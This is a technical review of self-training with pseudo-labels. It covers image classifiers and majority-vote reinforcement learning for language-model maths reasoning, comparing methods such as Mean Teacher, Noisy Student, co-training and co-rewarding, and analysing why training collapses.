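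$$r_t = -\frac{1}{M_t}\sum_{m=1}^{M_t}\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\log p_c(x_m)$$

For ten classes, this is 2.3 if the network gives every class the same probability. It is 4.1 if one class has 0.90 and the others share the rest equally, and 6.1 if that class has 0.99. Mixup lowered $r_t$. With 500 gold labels, the minimum $k$ lowered it only slightly further, yet the error more than halved. The gold labels must therefore have done more than reduce the network's certainty in its wrong predictions.

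### Dependence on the network

The results above are for a 13-layer network, and the same settings did not work for every network. With 500 gold labels, a Wide ResNet, which has about half as many parameters, had an error of 29.5%. Arazo and colleagues report that it fitted wrong pseudo-labels without properly learning the gold ones. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, cut the error to 14.1% at a rate of 0.1, but at a rate of 0.3 the error was 30.6%. Adding random color changes to dropout at 0.1 cut the error further, to 10.9%.

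With only 250 true labels, the 13-layer network still reached a test error of 9.4%, but the error was 24.8% for the Wide ResNet and 23.9% for a third network, PreAct ResNet-18. Arazo and colleagues do not count the PreAct ResNet-18 result as reasonable convergence. MixMatch, a 2019 method that combines mixup with consistency regularization, reached 11.1% with the same Wide ResNet.

FixMatch and FlexMatch later reached error rates of about 5% with 250 true labels or fewer. Both rely on heavily distorted images. Arazo and colleagues did not use such images, but they suggested that better augmentation might solve the problem that arose with 250 labels.

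### Gold labels for stopping and selecting

In language models, a small set of gold labels can help even if the model never trains on it. Shafayat and colleagues needed only about 170 gold-labeled problems to decide when to stop majority-vote training. But early stopping doesn't change the reward, so the model would still collapse if training continued.

Shafayat and colleagues also used gold labels to select easier training problems. They kept the third of DAPO that the original model solved most often and trained on its majority votes. The model did not collapse in three passes through this subset and reached accuracy comparable to gold-label training on all of DAPO. Selecting the problems with the largest majorities, which requires no gold labels, also worked.

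### Mixing gold labels into majority-vote training

Since 16 gold labels in a batch of 100 helped image classifiers so much, a similar share might be expected to stabilize a language model. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, tested this on DAPO with three Qwen3 base models. They used gold labels for 20% of the problems and majority votes for the rest. The average accuracies on six mathematics tests were:

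| Labels used in training | 1.7B model | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority votes only | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| 20% gold, chosen at random | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| 20% gold, chosen by largest gap | 22.8% | 35.0% | 39.5% |
| 20% gold, chosen by CARE | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| All gold | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

Adding randomly chosen gold labels to the pseudo-labels made almost no difference, and most of the mixed runs still collapsed. Training on the same gold labels alone, without the other 80% of the problems, gave better results than the mixture, so the pseudo-labels were harmful. When Wang and colleagues removed only the wrong majority votes, training became stable, which is strong evidence that these votes caused the collapse.

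The contrast with images may come partly from how the two kinds of training use a gold label. With cross-entropy, a gold label has the largest effect when the classifier is confidently wrong. In reinforcement learning that scores each rollout relative to the average reward for the problem, every score is 0 if every rollout is wrong, so the gold label has no effect once the model always gives a wrong answer.

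Wang and colleagues choose problems by the distance between the scores that the gold label would give, $A$, and those that the majority vote gives, $\tilde A$:

$$s = \lVert A - \tilde A\rVert_2$$

Suppose there are ten rollouts and a wrong answer wins with four votes. If three of the others are correct, the gap is 5.5. If none are, the gold scores are all zero and the gap is 3.2. The measure thus favors problems where the correct answer appears but loses the vote.

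Computing the gap requires the gold label, so the third row of the table is not a practical method. CARE instead uses two small classifiers, which take the model's internal states, the rollout lengths and the vote split as inputs. The first picks out the problems whose majority answer is probably right, and these keep their pseudo-labels at reduced weight. The second predicts the gap for the remaining problems. CARE gets gold labels for those with the largest predicted gaps and drops the rest from training.

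CARE did better than selection by the true gap, even though CARE had to estimate the gap. This is probably because CARE discarded doubtful pseudo-labels, while the other method trained on all of them. CARE's advantage in the table therefore comes from both better use of gold labels and fewer wrong pseudo-labels. Choosing problems at random in the second stage lowered accuracy, so the predicted gap also contributed.

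Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *TRAPO*, also found that simply mixing unlabeled problems with labeled ones barely changed accuracy. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 39.4% after training on 1,000 gold-labeled problems. Adding 3,000 unlabeled problems gave 39.2% with majority-vote rewards and between 39.7% and 40.0% with three confidence rewards.

TRAPO selects unlabeled problems by how the model's performance on them changes. After each epoch, it records the share of rollouts that match the gold label or, for unlabeled problems, the majority answer. It then trains on the unlabeled problems whose records are most similar to the average for gold-labeled ones. This raised accuracy to 42.6%, close to the 43.1% reached with 4,000 gold labels. The selection can make mistakes, because a growing majority for a wrong answer can produce the same record as real learning. But Yang and colleagues found that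 accuracy was over 40 points higher on the 10% of problems with the most similar records than on the 10% with the least similar.

They also claim that TRAPO with 4,000 gold labels and 12,000 unlabeled problems beat training on 45,000 gold labels in every test. But their results show the two nearly tied on average, 45.6% against 45.5%, with TRAPO scoring lower on AIME 2024 and AMC.

In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) found that far fewer gold labels could be enough. They asked a model whether its answer to a grade-school mathematics problem was correct, and used the log-probability of "Yes" as the reward. Accuracy rose above 90% but later collapsed while the reward kept rising. When they included the true answer in that question for 10% of the problems, accuracy stayed stable. With 1%, it declined only slightly.

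The logarithmic reward may explain why so few gold labels sufficed. If a correct solution gets a "Yes" probability of 0.99 and a wrong one gets 0.95, their rewards differ by only 0.04. If seeing the true answer lowers the wrong solution's probability to 0.01, the difference grows to 4.6. Rentschler and Roberts did not divide the rewards by their standard deviation, so one such problem could influence the update as much as a hundred others. The problems were also easy enough that most of them probably still had some correct rollouts.

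### How much exploration prevents collapse

Exploration here means any term in the reward or loss that spreads probability over several answers, so that correct ones stay among the rollouts. *RESTRAIN* (2025) takes a related approach by giving weight to all the sampled answers instead of only the most frequent one, much as a soft pseudo-label does, and reports less collapse than with majority voting.

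Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, calculate how strong exploration has to be. They consider a single problem with $n$ possible answers and a softmax policy. The reward for answer $i$ is the probability that another sample agrees with it, $p_i$, and exploration pulls the policy toward the uniform distribution with strength $c$. The logit of answer $i$ then changes at the rate

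$$\dot z_i = p_i\Bigl(p_i - \sum_j p_j^2\Bigr) + c\left(\frac{1}{n} - p_i\right)$$

Suppose the leading answer has probability $M$ and the others share the rest equally. Setting the leader's rate to zero and canceling the common factor $nM - 1$ gives the strength at which the two terms balance:

$$c = \frac{n}{n-1}\,M(1-M)$$

This equals $1/n$ when the leader has no advantage, at $M = 1/n$, and reaches its maximum of $n/(4(n-1))$ at $M = 1/2$. These two values separate three regimes. For ten answers, they are 0.10 and 0.28:

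- Below 0.10, the policy almost always ends up giving one answer more than 90% of the probability.
- Between 0.10 and 0.28, the outcome depends on the starting policy.
- Above 0.28, the policy always becomes uniform.

In the middle regime, a policy whose leading answer starts at 0.20 avoids collapse if $c$ is above 0.18. If the leading answer starts at 0.40, $c$ has to be above 0.27. Exploration is therefore most effective early, before one answer has a large lead.

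These boundaries apply only to this reward. For a majority vote among 16 samples, the corresponding values are 0.36 and 0.77. Pulling the policy toward uniform also has a drawback, since a uniform policy gives the correct answer no more probability than any other.

A bonus for rare answers can leave the policy with a preference. If $N$ of $G$ samples give the same answer, each gets a bonus of $-c_b\log(N/G)$. Near collapse, a typical group has $G-1$ samples with the leading answer and one with another. The leading samples earn 1 from the majority vote plus a bonus of $c_b\log\frac{G}{G-1}$, while the odd one earns only its bonus, $c_b\log G$. The odd sample has the higher total if

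$$c_b > \frac{1}{\log(G-1)}$$

which is 0.37 for 16 samples and 0.51 for eight.

This threshold applies when the bonus is added to the reward before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. When nearly all samples agree, that deviation is small, so the division magnifies the vote. A bonus added after the division isn't magnified, so it has to be two to three times as large to keep a varied policy from collapsing. With 16 samples, it has to be about four times as large to reverse an existing collapse.

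### The test on MATH-500

Hwang and Hwang tested the bonus with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 128 MATH-500 problems, chosen so that the original majority answer was wrong on half of them. They used eight samples per problem and a coefficient of 0.6, slightly above the predicted threshold. They counted a problem as collapsed when at least 95% of its readable answers agreed, and excluded problems that were already close to that level at the start.

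After 200 steps without the bonus, 66% to 79% of the problems had collapsed, depending on the random seed. When the bonus was added before the division, at most 2% collapsed, compared with 62% to 77% when the same bonus was added after it. The calculation predicts this difference.

The bonus raised the chance of at least one correct answer in 32 samples (pass@32) to 71.0%, compared with 56.1% without it. But it removed most of the gain in single-answer accuracy (pass@1), which rose from 35.4% before training to 36.5% with the bonus and 48.1% without it.

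Extra correct answers are useful only if there is a way to pick them out. When a separate reward model chose the best of 32 samples, accuracy was 56.9% for the model trained with the bonus and 52.6% for the model trained without it. But the untrained model reached 60.3%, so on these problems it would have been better to skip the training and just use the reward model to choose among the untrained model's samples.

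### Why exploration can't overturn a wrong majority

Hwang and Hwang also prove that exploration can't make a less likely answer overtake a more likely one if its updates treat all answers alike. The two answers would first have to become equally likely, and each later update would then change both probabilities equally, so neither could move ahead. Such exploration can still keep a correct minority answer available.

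The proof treats each problem separately and assumes exact gradients. In a real model, training on other problems also changes the shared weights, which is how 13 wrong majority answers became right in Wilson and colleagues' experiment. In Hwang and Hwang's multiple-choice test, the leading answer also changed for some questions after they had collapsed. Within a single problem, reversing the order requires a signal that distinguishes correct from incorrect answers, such as a gold label or an external verifier.

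## Separating the teacher from the student

A training method can delay the feedback from a model's errors to its labels even without a signal that tells right answers from wrong ones. When one network is both teacher and student, an update that makes "horse" more likely for a photograph of a deer immediately affects that photograph's next label. If a separate set of weights produces the labels, the labels stay the same until the error reaches those weights. The protection depends on how different the two sets of weights are and how long they stay different.

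### A teacher that averages past students

Tarvainen and Valpola built their Mean Teacher by averaging the student's weights over time. An earlier method, Temporal Ensembling, averaged the network's past predictions for each picture, but those averages changed only once per epoch. Mean Teacher updates its average after every training step:

$$\theta'_t = \alpha\,\theta'_{t-1} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_t$$

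Here $\theta_t$ are the student's weights after step $t$, $\theta'_t$ are the teacher's, and $\alpha$ is the decay. Gradient descent changes only the student.

The student's weights from $k$ steps ago count for $(1-\alpha)\alpha^k$ in this average, so their average age is $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ steps. If the student's weights jump to a new value and stay there, the teacher covers a share $1-\alpha^n$ of the distance in $n$ steps:

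| Decay | Average age | Covered after 50 steps | After 1,000 steps | After 5,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 99 steps | 39% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 0.999 | 999 steps | 5% | 63% | 99% |

With a decay of 0.999, a mistake that the student corrects within 50 steps hardly affects the teacher, while one that lasts 5,000 steps passes to it almost completely. Tarvainen and Valpola used 0.99 early in training, when the student improves quickly and its old weights soon become outdated, and 0.999 afterward.

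They compared Mean Teacher with the Π-Model, in which the teacher has the same weights as the student. The average test errors over ten runs were:

| Dataset and gold labels | Gold labels only | Π-Model | Mean Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers, 250 | 27.77% | 9.69% | 4.35% |
| House numbers, 1,000 | 12.32% | 4.95% | 3.95% |
| CIFAR-10, 1,000 | 46.43% | 27.36% | 21.55% |
| CIFAR-10, 4,000 | 20.66% | 13.20% | 12.31% |

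Averaging helped most when gold labels were scarce. The benefit could come from more accurate labels as well as from the delay, because after an initial period, a network with averaged weights predicts more accurately than the latest student.

### The teacher catches up

The gap between the two networks depends on how fast the student is changing. If the student's weights move a distance $d$ per step in a straight line, a teacher with a decay of 0.999 trails by $999d$. As training converges, $d$ shrinks toward zero and so does the gap. Ke, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Dual Student*, point out that the moving average of a converging sequence has the same limit as the sequence.

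Ke and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 that the distance between a student and its averaged teacher approached zero over training, while two independently trained networks stayed apart in both weights and predictions. They argue that if the student is persistently wrong about an example, the averaged teacher will accumulate the mistake and reinforce it in the student. In their one illustration, a student guided by Mean Teacher never corrected a misclassified example, while a student with an independent partner corrected it quickly. A single example shows that such errors can persist, but not how common they are. A teacher that converges to a mostly accurate student will also give mostly accurate labels.

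Dual Student replaces the averaged teacher with a second student that has the same design but different starting weights. Training the two to agree on every example would make them converge and spread their errors, so each learns from the other only on certain examples. An example is stable for a network if the network predicts the same class for two slightly different versions of it and is confident about at least one. If the example is stable for only one network, that network teaches the other. If it is stable for both, the network whose two predictions are closer together teaches the other. If it is stable for neither, neither network learns from the other on that example.

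With this method, the error of a 13-layer network fell from 16.84% to 12.39% on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 gold labels, and from 34.10% to 31.56% on CIFAR-100 with 10,000. Training four students instead of two helped further, but using more than four did not. Like a confidence threshold, the stability test lets confident mistakes through.

### A fixed teacher for each round

Another way to keep the teacher from following the student is to hold it fixed for a whole round. Xie, Luong and colleagues (2019), in *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification*, did this on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes:

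1. Train a teacher on the gold-labeled pictures.
2. Use it to label 300 million other pictures, without adding noise to the teacher.
3. Train an equally large or larger student on both sets, with noise.
4. Make the student the new teacher and repeat from step 2.

The noise consists of distorted pictures, dropout, and stochastic depth, which skips random layers of the network during training. It keeps the student from just copying the teacher, because the student has to give the teacher's answer from a distorted picture and with parts of its network switched off. Tarvainen and Valpola found that Mean Teacher also needed noise, from either altered pictures or dropout, to perform acceptably.

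Noisy Student reached 88.4% accuracy on ImageNet, 2.0 points above the previous best model, which required 3.5 billion weakly labeled Instagram pictures. The gains were larger on harder tests. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that classifiers often get wrong, accuracy rose from 61.0% to 83.7%. On corrupted pictures, the error score fell from 45.7 to 28.3. These results reflect the whole procedure, including the larger networks and the extra pictures, so they don't show how much the fixed teacher contributed.

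When the student becomes the next teacher, its errors still enter the new labels. *Design Choices for Enhancing Noisy Student Self-Training* (Radhakrishnan, Davis and colleagues, 2024) attributes a plateau after only a few rounds to the student overfitting to the teacher's wrong labels, so that the labels stop improving. The paper takes this plateau as its starting point and doesn't measure it round by round. It reports the best test score from three rounds, which makes every version look slightly better than it would in use.

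They tested several parts of the method on images of house numbers, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-100 with 10,000 gold labels, the initial teacher was 63.9% accurate. Students that started from random weights reached only 62.2% with soft labels and 59.2% with hard labels. When each student started from the best earlier weights, accuracy rose to 65.9%. Starting from random weights makes the student more different from its teacher but discards what the earlier network learned from clean data.

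Nor did a larger student help much by itself. After improving how they selected and sampled the pseudo-labels, Radhakrishnan and colleagues compared three combinations of network sizes:

| Teacher and student | House numbers | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small teacher, larger student | 84.3% | 88.2% | 69.2% |
| Both small | 84.3% | 88.5% | 69.8% |
| Both large | 86.7% | 89.1% | 71.1% |

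Making only the student larger gave no advantage over using two small networks, but making both larger helped on every dataset. The larger initial teacher probably gave more accurate labels. In these experiments, good labels mattered more than a difference in size between teacher and student.

### A separate output layer for pseudo-labels

In both Mean Teacher and Noisy Student, the teacher's weights eventually come from a student that trained on pseudo-labels. In *Debiased Self-Training for Semi-Supervised Learning*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2022) keep part of the labeller from ever training on pseudo-labels.

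They first divide the labelling errors by origin. Data bias is the share of a class's examples that the labeller gets wrong before self-training begins. It depends on which pictures have gold labels and on what the network learned in any earlier training. Training bias is the change in that share that self-training causes. With four gold labels per class on CIFAR-100, FixMatch raised the accuracy of some classes from 60% to 80% and lowered that of others from 15% to 0%. The classes that improved have a training bias of −20 points. Those that got worse have a data bias of 85%, and the training bias adds 15 points.

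To limit training bias, Debiased Self-Training puts two output layers, or heads, on one shared network, as in the design Amini and colleagues describe. The main head trains only on gold labels and produces the pseudo-labels. The pseudo head trains only on those pseudo-labels and is no longer needed after training.

Tarvainen and Valpola had also tried two output layers, one for classification and one for consistency, with a penalty that kept them similar. Moderate separation worked well and removed the need to phase in the consistency loss, but too much separation hurt performance.

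A third head addresses data bias. Training chooses it to fit the gold labels while contradicting as many pseudo-labels as possible:

$$h_{\text{worst}} = \arg\max_{h'}\,\bigl[L_{\text{pseudo}}(h') - L_{\text{gold}}(h')\bigr]$$

Suppose this head can classify every gold-labeled picture correctly and still classify half of the other deer as horses. The gold labels then don't determine where those deer belong. Training changes the shared features until even the worst-case head's predictions match the pseudo-labels, which moves the pictures away from the boundary. But the formula uses pseudo-labels in place of the true labels. If the main head mislabels a whole group of deer as horses, the same step can move that group further onto the horse side.

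Chen, Jiang and colleagues added these parts one at a time to a pretrained network on CIFAR-100, with four gold labels per class:

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| FixMatch | 53.1% |
| Two heads that label for each other | 53.4% |
| Main head and pseudo head | 60.6% |
| Main head, pseudo head and worst-case head | 70.4% |

Two heads that generated pseudo-labels for each other gained almost nothing, since both still trained on pseudo-labels. Training the main head without pseudo-labels added over seven points and helped the weakest classes most. Average accuracy on the 20 worst classes rose from 1.0% with FixMatch to 28.5% with the pseudo head, and adding the worst-case head raised it to 34.5%.

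The paper's headline gains are relative improvements of 6.3% over earlier methods on standard datasets and 18.9% over FixMatch on 13 tasks. On the standard datasets, for example, adding the method to FlexMatch raised average accuracy from 78.8% to 83.6%, a gain of 4.8 points. On 11 datasets with a network pretrained on labeled pictures, adding it to FixMatch raised the average from 59.3% to 71.1%, a gain of 11.8 points, or 19.9% in relative terms.

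The method also improved the other two kinds of teacher. On CIFAR-100 with 400 gold labels, it raised Mean Teacher from 56.0% to 62.7% and Noisy Student from 52.8% to 68.9%. Without it, Noisy Student did no better than FixMatch, so holding the teacher fixed for a round was not enough when the initial labels were this poor.

### Frozen labels for language models

In majority-vote training, the teacher is the copy of the model whose majority answers become the labels. SRT uses the current policy as the teacher, and Shafayat and colleagues made its training more stable by fixing the labels in advance with the original model's majority answers.

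Fixed labels remove the reward for the simplest kind of collapse. A policy that ends every rollout in 0 earns a reward only on problems the original model also answered with 0.

The cost is that the labels no longer keep pace with the policy. Wilson and colleagues measured this in their majority-vote run of Qwen3-4B-Base. At step 20, they took the current policy's rollouts and scored them in two ways, once with the current majority answers and once with those of the original model:

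| Source of the labels | Correct labels | Share of the gold update delivered | Misdirection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy | 35% | 98% | 0.24 |
| Original model | 33% | 63% | 0.29 |

The frozen labels were nearly as accurate as the current votes but moved the model much less in the gold direction. These figures put the frozen-label update about 25° away from the gold update, compared with 14° for the update from current votes.

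Labels of equal accuracy can differ this much because some problems affect the update more than others. Wilson and colleagues attribute the difference to sharpening, in which the policy's votes become more concentrated during training. Suppose the policy samples 16 rollouts for each of two problems. On problem A, it now gives the correct answer ten times and the original model's majority answer, which was wrong, only three times. On problem B, it gives the correct answer twice and a wrong answer wins with five votes, although the original model's majority answer was correct. The current votes and the original model's frozen labels are therefore each right on one problem.

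A rollout's score is its reward minus the average for the problem. If the rollout gradients are equally long and unrelated to one another, multiplying each rollout's gold score by its score under the other label, and adding up the products, measures the push in the gold direction:

| Problem | Gold label | Current vote | Frozen label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct answer now common | 3.750 | 3.750 | −1.875 |
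| B: correct answer still rare | 1.750 | −0.625 | 1.750 |
| Total | 5.500 | 3.125 | −0.125 |

The current votes recover 57% of the gold update, while the frozen labels recover a slightly negative share. Current votes tend to be right on problems where correct rollouts are common, and these problems have a large effect on the update. Frozen labels can be wrong on those same problems and push the policy away from answers it has already learned.

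This measurement is consistent with the stable training that Shafayat and colleagues saw. Wilson and colleagues scored one batch with frozen labels and did not train on them, and a longer run can make up for some of the shorter steps. The two experiments also used different models. But frozen labels can't improve. If training on other problems makes the correct answer the most frequent one, a vote by the current model will start to reward it, while a wrong frozen label will keep rewarding the wrong answer.

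A slowly updated copy of the policy is a compromise between the two, and one version of Co-rewarding, a 2025 method, takes its labels from such a copy. The decay has to suit the length of the run. With a decay of 0.999, the original model would still make up 61% of the average after 500 steps, around the time SRT peaked on DAPO, so the labels would barely change. With 0.99, the original model's share would be below 1% and the labels would trail the policy by about 100 steps. That delay would filter out brief swings in the votes, but if the policy kept giving the same wrong answer for several hundred steps, the copy would start giving it too.

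## Several models or views that label for one another

A slowly updated copy of a model eventually repeats the model's mistakes, because it learns only from that model. A labeller that works from different evidence may not make the same mistakes. Co-training therefore gives two classifiers different descriptions of the same examples and lets each label examples for the other.

### Co-training on web pages

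Blum and Mitchell (1998) used web pages to introduce co-training in *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*. One classifier sees only the words on a page, and the other sees only the words in links that point to it. A link that reads "my advisor" suggests that the page is a faculty member's home page, whatever the page itself contains. The first classifier can then learn from that page which words faculty members tend to use.

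Their experiment used 1,051 pages from four computer science departments, and the task was to find course home pages, which made up 22% of the collection. They started with only 12 gold labels, three for course pages and nine for others, and ran 30 rounds of four steps:

1. Train both classifiers on the labeled pages.
2. From a random pool of 75 unlabeled pages, let each classifier pick the page it most confidently calls a course page and the three it most confidently calls something else.
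3. Add these pages, with their pseudo-labels, to the training set that both classifiers share.
4. Refill the pool.

Picking one course page for every three others roughly matches the data and keeps either class from taking over the pseudo-labels. The average test errors over five random splits were:

| Training | Page text | Link text | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 gold labels only | 12.9% | 12.4% | 11.1% |
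| Co-training | 6.2% | 11.6% | 5.0% |

Co-training halved the error of the text classifier but hardly helped the link classifier, perhaps because links contain so few words. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from exchanging labels, because both classifiers trained on all the pseudo-labels, including their own, and neither was compared with a classifier that labeled pages only for itself.

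### How independence turns systematic errors into noise

Blum and Mitchell also proved a theorem about co-training. It assumes that each description, or view, is enough to determine the class, and that the two views are independent given the class. Among course pages, for example, the words in the links must be independent of the words on the page. Under these assumptions, an algorithm that can learn despite random label noise can train an arbitrarily accurate classifier for one view, using only unlabeled data and any starting classifier for the other view that does somewhat better than chance.

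Suppose the link classifier marks 10% of all pages as course pages and is right about 60% of them. It then finds 27% of the course pages, wrongly marks 5% of the others, and mislabels 20% of the collection overall. These errors can be completely systematic. For example, the classifier might mark every page whose links contain "notes", including pages of notes from research seminars.

Under independence, the seminar pages that the link classifier wrongly labels "course" have the same mix of words as other non-course pages. Nothing in the text predicts which pages have wrong labels, so the text classifier can't learn the link classifier's mistake. It can only learn that some pages have a 27% chance of being labeled "course" and others a 5% chance, and this difference separates the true classes.

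A classifier that simply went by the most common label would still call every page "other", since 73% of course pages have that label. The proof therefore evens out the noise. Randomly changing 40% of the "other" labels to "course" leaves 43% of the labels wrong in each class, and with enough data the correct majority shows through. This works whenever the two error rates add up to less than 1. Their sum is

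$$\alpha + \beta = 1 - \frac{c\,(q-p)}{p(1-p)}$$

where $p$ is the share of course pages in the collection, $c$ is the share of pages that the link classifier marks, and $q$ is the share of marked pages that are course pages. The sum is below 1 whenever $q$ is greater than $p$.

Real views are rarely this independent. A seminar page whose links contain "notes" probably also contains the word "notes", so the text classifier can still learn the mistake. Blum and Mitchell remark that the theorem makes the independence assumption look less plausible. Under full independence, unlabeled pages alone would rule out every pair of classifiers except the correct pair, its exact opposite, and the two pairs that give every page the same label.

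### What agreement is worth

Independent views also make agreement between two classifiers informative. *PAC Generalization Bounds for Co-training* (Dasgupta, Littman and McAllester, 2001) proves that the classifiers' disagreement on unlabeled data then limits the error of each. If one classifier contradicts a share $d$ of the other's labels for every class, its error on each class is at most $d/(1-2d)$, given enough data. For example, a disagreement of 10% guarantees an error of at most 12.5%. One still needs a few gold labels to find out which class is which.

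That guarantee does not hold without independence. Suppose two labellers choose between two classes and each is wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right on $0.8 \times 0.8 = 64\%$ of the examples and both are wrong on $0.2 \times 0.2 = 4\%$. They therefore agree on 68% of the examples, and $64/68$, or about 94%, of the agreed labels are right. If they make exactly the same errors, they agree on every example, and only 80% of the labels are right.

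| How often B is wrong when A is wrong | Both right | Both wrong | Accuracy of agreed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (independent) | 64% | 4% | 94% |
| 50% | 70% | 10% | 88% |
| 100% (fully shared) | 80% | 20% | 80% |

As the models' errors become more alike, the models agree more often, but their agreement becomes less reliable. High agreement is therefore a bad sign if the models share errors and a good one otherwise, and the unlabeled data alone isn't enough to determine which is the case.

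### Expansion instead of independence

Balcan, Blum and Yang (2004), in *Co-Training and Expansion*, show that co-training can succeed under a much weaker condition. Among the true course pages, let $S_1$ be the pages that the text classifier confidently recognizes and $S_2$ those that the link classifier does. The condition is

$$\Pr(\text{exactly one of } S_1, S_2) \ge \varepsilon\,\min\{\Pr(\text{both}),\ \Pr(\text{neither})\}$$

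With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, if both classifiers recognize the same 10% of the course pages and miss most of the rest, at least another 2% must be pages that only one of them recognizes. The other classifier can learn something new from these pages. If there are none, co-training stops.

Suppose the pages form clusters in each view, and each text cluster occurs with only three link clusters. If the views were independent given the class, each text cluster would occur with every link cluster of the same class. Labels can still spread between clusters over many rounds if the clusters are well connected. This also explains why co-training needs more than one round, since one is enough under independence.

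The proof makes its own demanding assumption that neither classifier is ever confident and wrong. Balcan and colleagues drop this assumption in a rough calculation for two classes of equal size, where a share $\eta$ of the connections joins clusters of opposite classes. Early on, each doubling of the correctly recognized examples raises the ratio of false to correct ones by $\eta/2$. With $\eta = 1\%$, the ratio is only 4% after eight doublings. But once the program has found nearly all the true examples, the number of false ones keeps growing.

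Accuracy therefore rises and then falls, as it does in majority-vote training of language models. By their calculation, accuracy peaks when the true-positive and false-positive rates add up to 1. If the classes are the same size, this happens when the program labels half of all examples positive. Simulations with 5,000 clusters per class roughly matched this calculation. Someone who knows how common the classes are could stop training at that point.

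### Two networks with the same input

Photographs rarely come with two separate descriptions. Later methods therefore train several classifiers on the same input and make them differ in other ways:

- Tri-training, from 2005, trains three classifiers on different random samples of the gold-labeled data. When two of them agree on an unlabeled example, the third can train on their label.
- Deep Co-Training, from 2018, trains networks to agree on unlabeled pictures while forcing them to have different weaknesses. It alters a picture slightly so as to mislead one network, then trains the other to keep its answer on the altered picture.
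- Co-teaching, also from 2018, deals with datasets that contain wrong labels. In each batch, each network selects the examples on which its loss is lowest, since their labels are most likely correct, and the other network trains on them.
- DivideMix, from 2020, uses one network's losses to divide the examples into probably clean and probably mislabeled ones for the other network. It then replaces the suspect labels with pseudo-labels averaged from both networks.

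Different starting weights or random samples make the networks' errors differ at first, but training on each other's labels or selections makes the networks more alike. Once they give the same predictions, the exchange is little better than self-training. Co-teaching+, a 2019 successor to Co-teaching, therefore selects only from examples on which the two networks disagree.

### A rephrased question as a second view

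Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Co-rewarding*, create a second view for language models by having a larger model, Qwen3-32B, rephrase each training problem without changing its meaning. The policy answers each version eight times, and the majority answer to each becomes the pseudo-label for the other. A second variant of the method takes the majority answer from a moving-average teacher, whose decay rises from 0.99 to 0.9999. A third variant combines the two by having the teacher answer the rephrased question.

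They trained three models on MATH, which has 7,500 problems, and on about 14,100 problems from DAPO. The average accuracies on four mathematics tests were:

| Training set and model | Majority vote | Rephrased question | Slow teacher | Both | Gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Qwen3-8B-Base | 58.6% | 60.3% | 60.3% | 59.9% | 60.3% |
| MATH, Qwen3-4B-Base | 55.7% | 57.5% | 56.2% | 57.7% | 58.6% |
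| MATH, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 38.8% | 40.9% | 40.6% | 41.8% | 39.7% |
| DAPO, Qwen3-8B-Base | 57.9% | 57.4% | 61.3% | 61.3% | 65.0% |
| DAPO, Qwen3-4B-Base | 46.9% | 51.0% | 58.1% | 58.4% | 60.6% |
| DAPO, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 35.0% | 36.1% | 39.0% | 38.9% | 40.7% |

The rephrased questions helped on MATH, but much of this gain came from having more questions. Qwen3-8B-Base reached 59.8% when Zhang and colleagues trained it on both versions of each problem with ordinary majority voting. Exchanging the labels added only 0.5 points. For the Llama model, the extra questions added 1.2 points and exchanging the labels added 0.9.

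Training with rephrased questions still collapsed on DAPO. The same policy answers both versions of a question, so a mistake that doesn't depend on the wording appears in both answers. A policy that answers 0 to everything would also still get a full reward. Training with the slow teacher remained stable on both training sets. After training on DAPO, Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 58.5% with a frozen teacher, 2.8 points less than with a teacher updated by moving average.

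The paper emphasizes that the slow teacher beat gold labels on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, by 94.0% to 87.2%. But in the same run, gold labels did better on the other three tests and on average.

### Voting across models

A vote among separately developed models seems closer to true co-training. In *Wisdom of the Crowd*, Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained four models from different developers on 700 mathematics problems. Each model gave 16 answers per problem, and all four trained on the answer that won the combined vote. Each vote counted in proportion to the model's self-consistency, the share of its answers that matched its most frequent one. The total of 64 votes per problem was the same as in the comparison runs, where each model voted alone.

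| Average accuracy on four tests | Untrained | Own majority vote | Plain joint vote | Weighted joint vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.9% | 40.3% | 39.7% | 40.6% |
| GLM-4-9B | 33.0% | 37.0% | 37.4% | 38.5% |
| InternLM3-8B-Instruct | 34.5% | 39.7% | 39.5% | 39.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.7% | 24.0% | 25.1% | 25.5% |
| Vote among all four | 48.7% | 48.1% | 49.6% | 50.9% |

The paper's headline gain of 16.7% is relative to the untrained models. Compared with single-model voting, the weighted joint vote added between 0.2 and 1.5 points, and a plain joint vote helped only two of the four models. The last row is more favorable to joint voting, since training each model on its own votes made the four slightly worse as a group, while training on joint votes made them better.

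The weighting can favor an overconfident model, a risk that the averages don't show. Suppose one model gives the same wrong answer 15 times out of 16, while two others each give the correct answer 10 times out of 16. The correct answer wins a plain count by 20 to 15. With weights, the wrong answer gets $15 \times 15/16 = 14.1$ and the correct one gets $2 \times 10 \times 10/16 = 12.5$, so the wrong answer wins.

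Yuan and colleagues justify joint voting with a calculation that assumes the models' biases are independent and average zero. They consider the assumption reasonable because the models have different developers, designs and training data, but they didn't test it. If the biases are correlated, averaging leaves part of them. With a correlation of 0.5, the average over four models has 62.5% of a single model's variance, and adding more models can't bring it below 50%.

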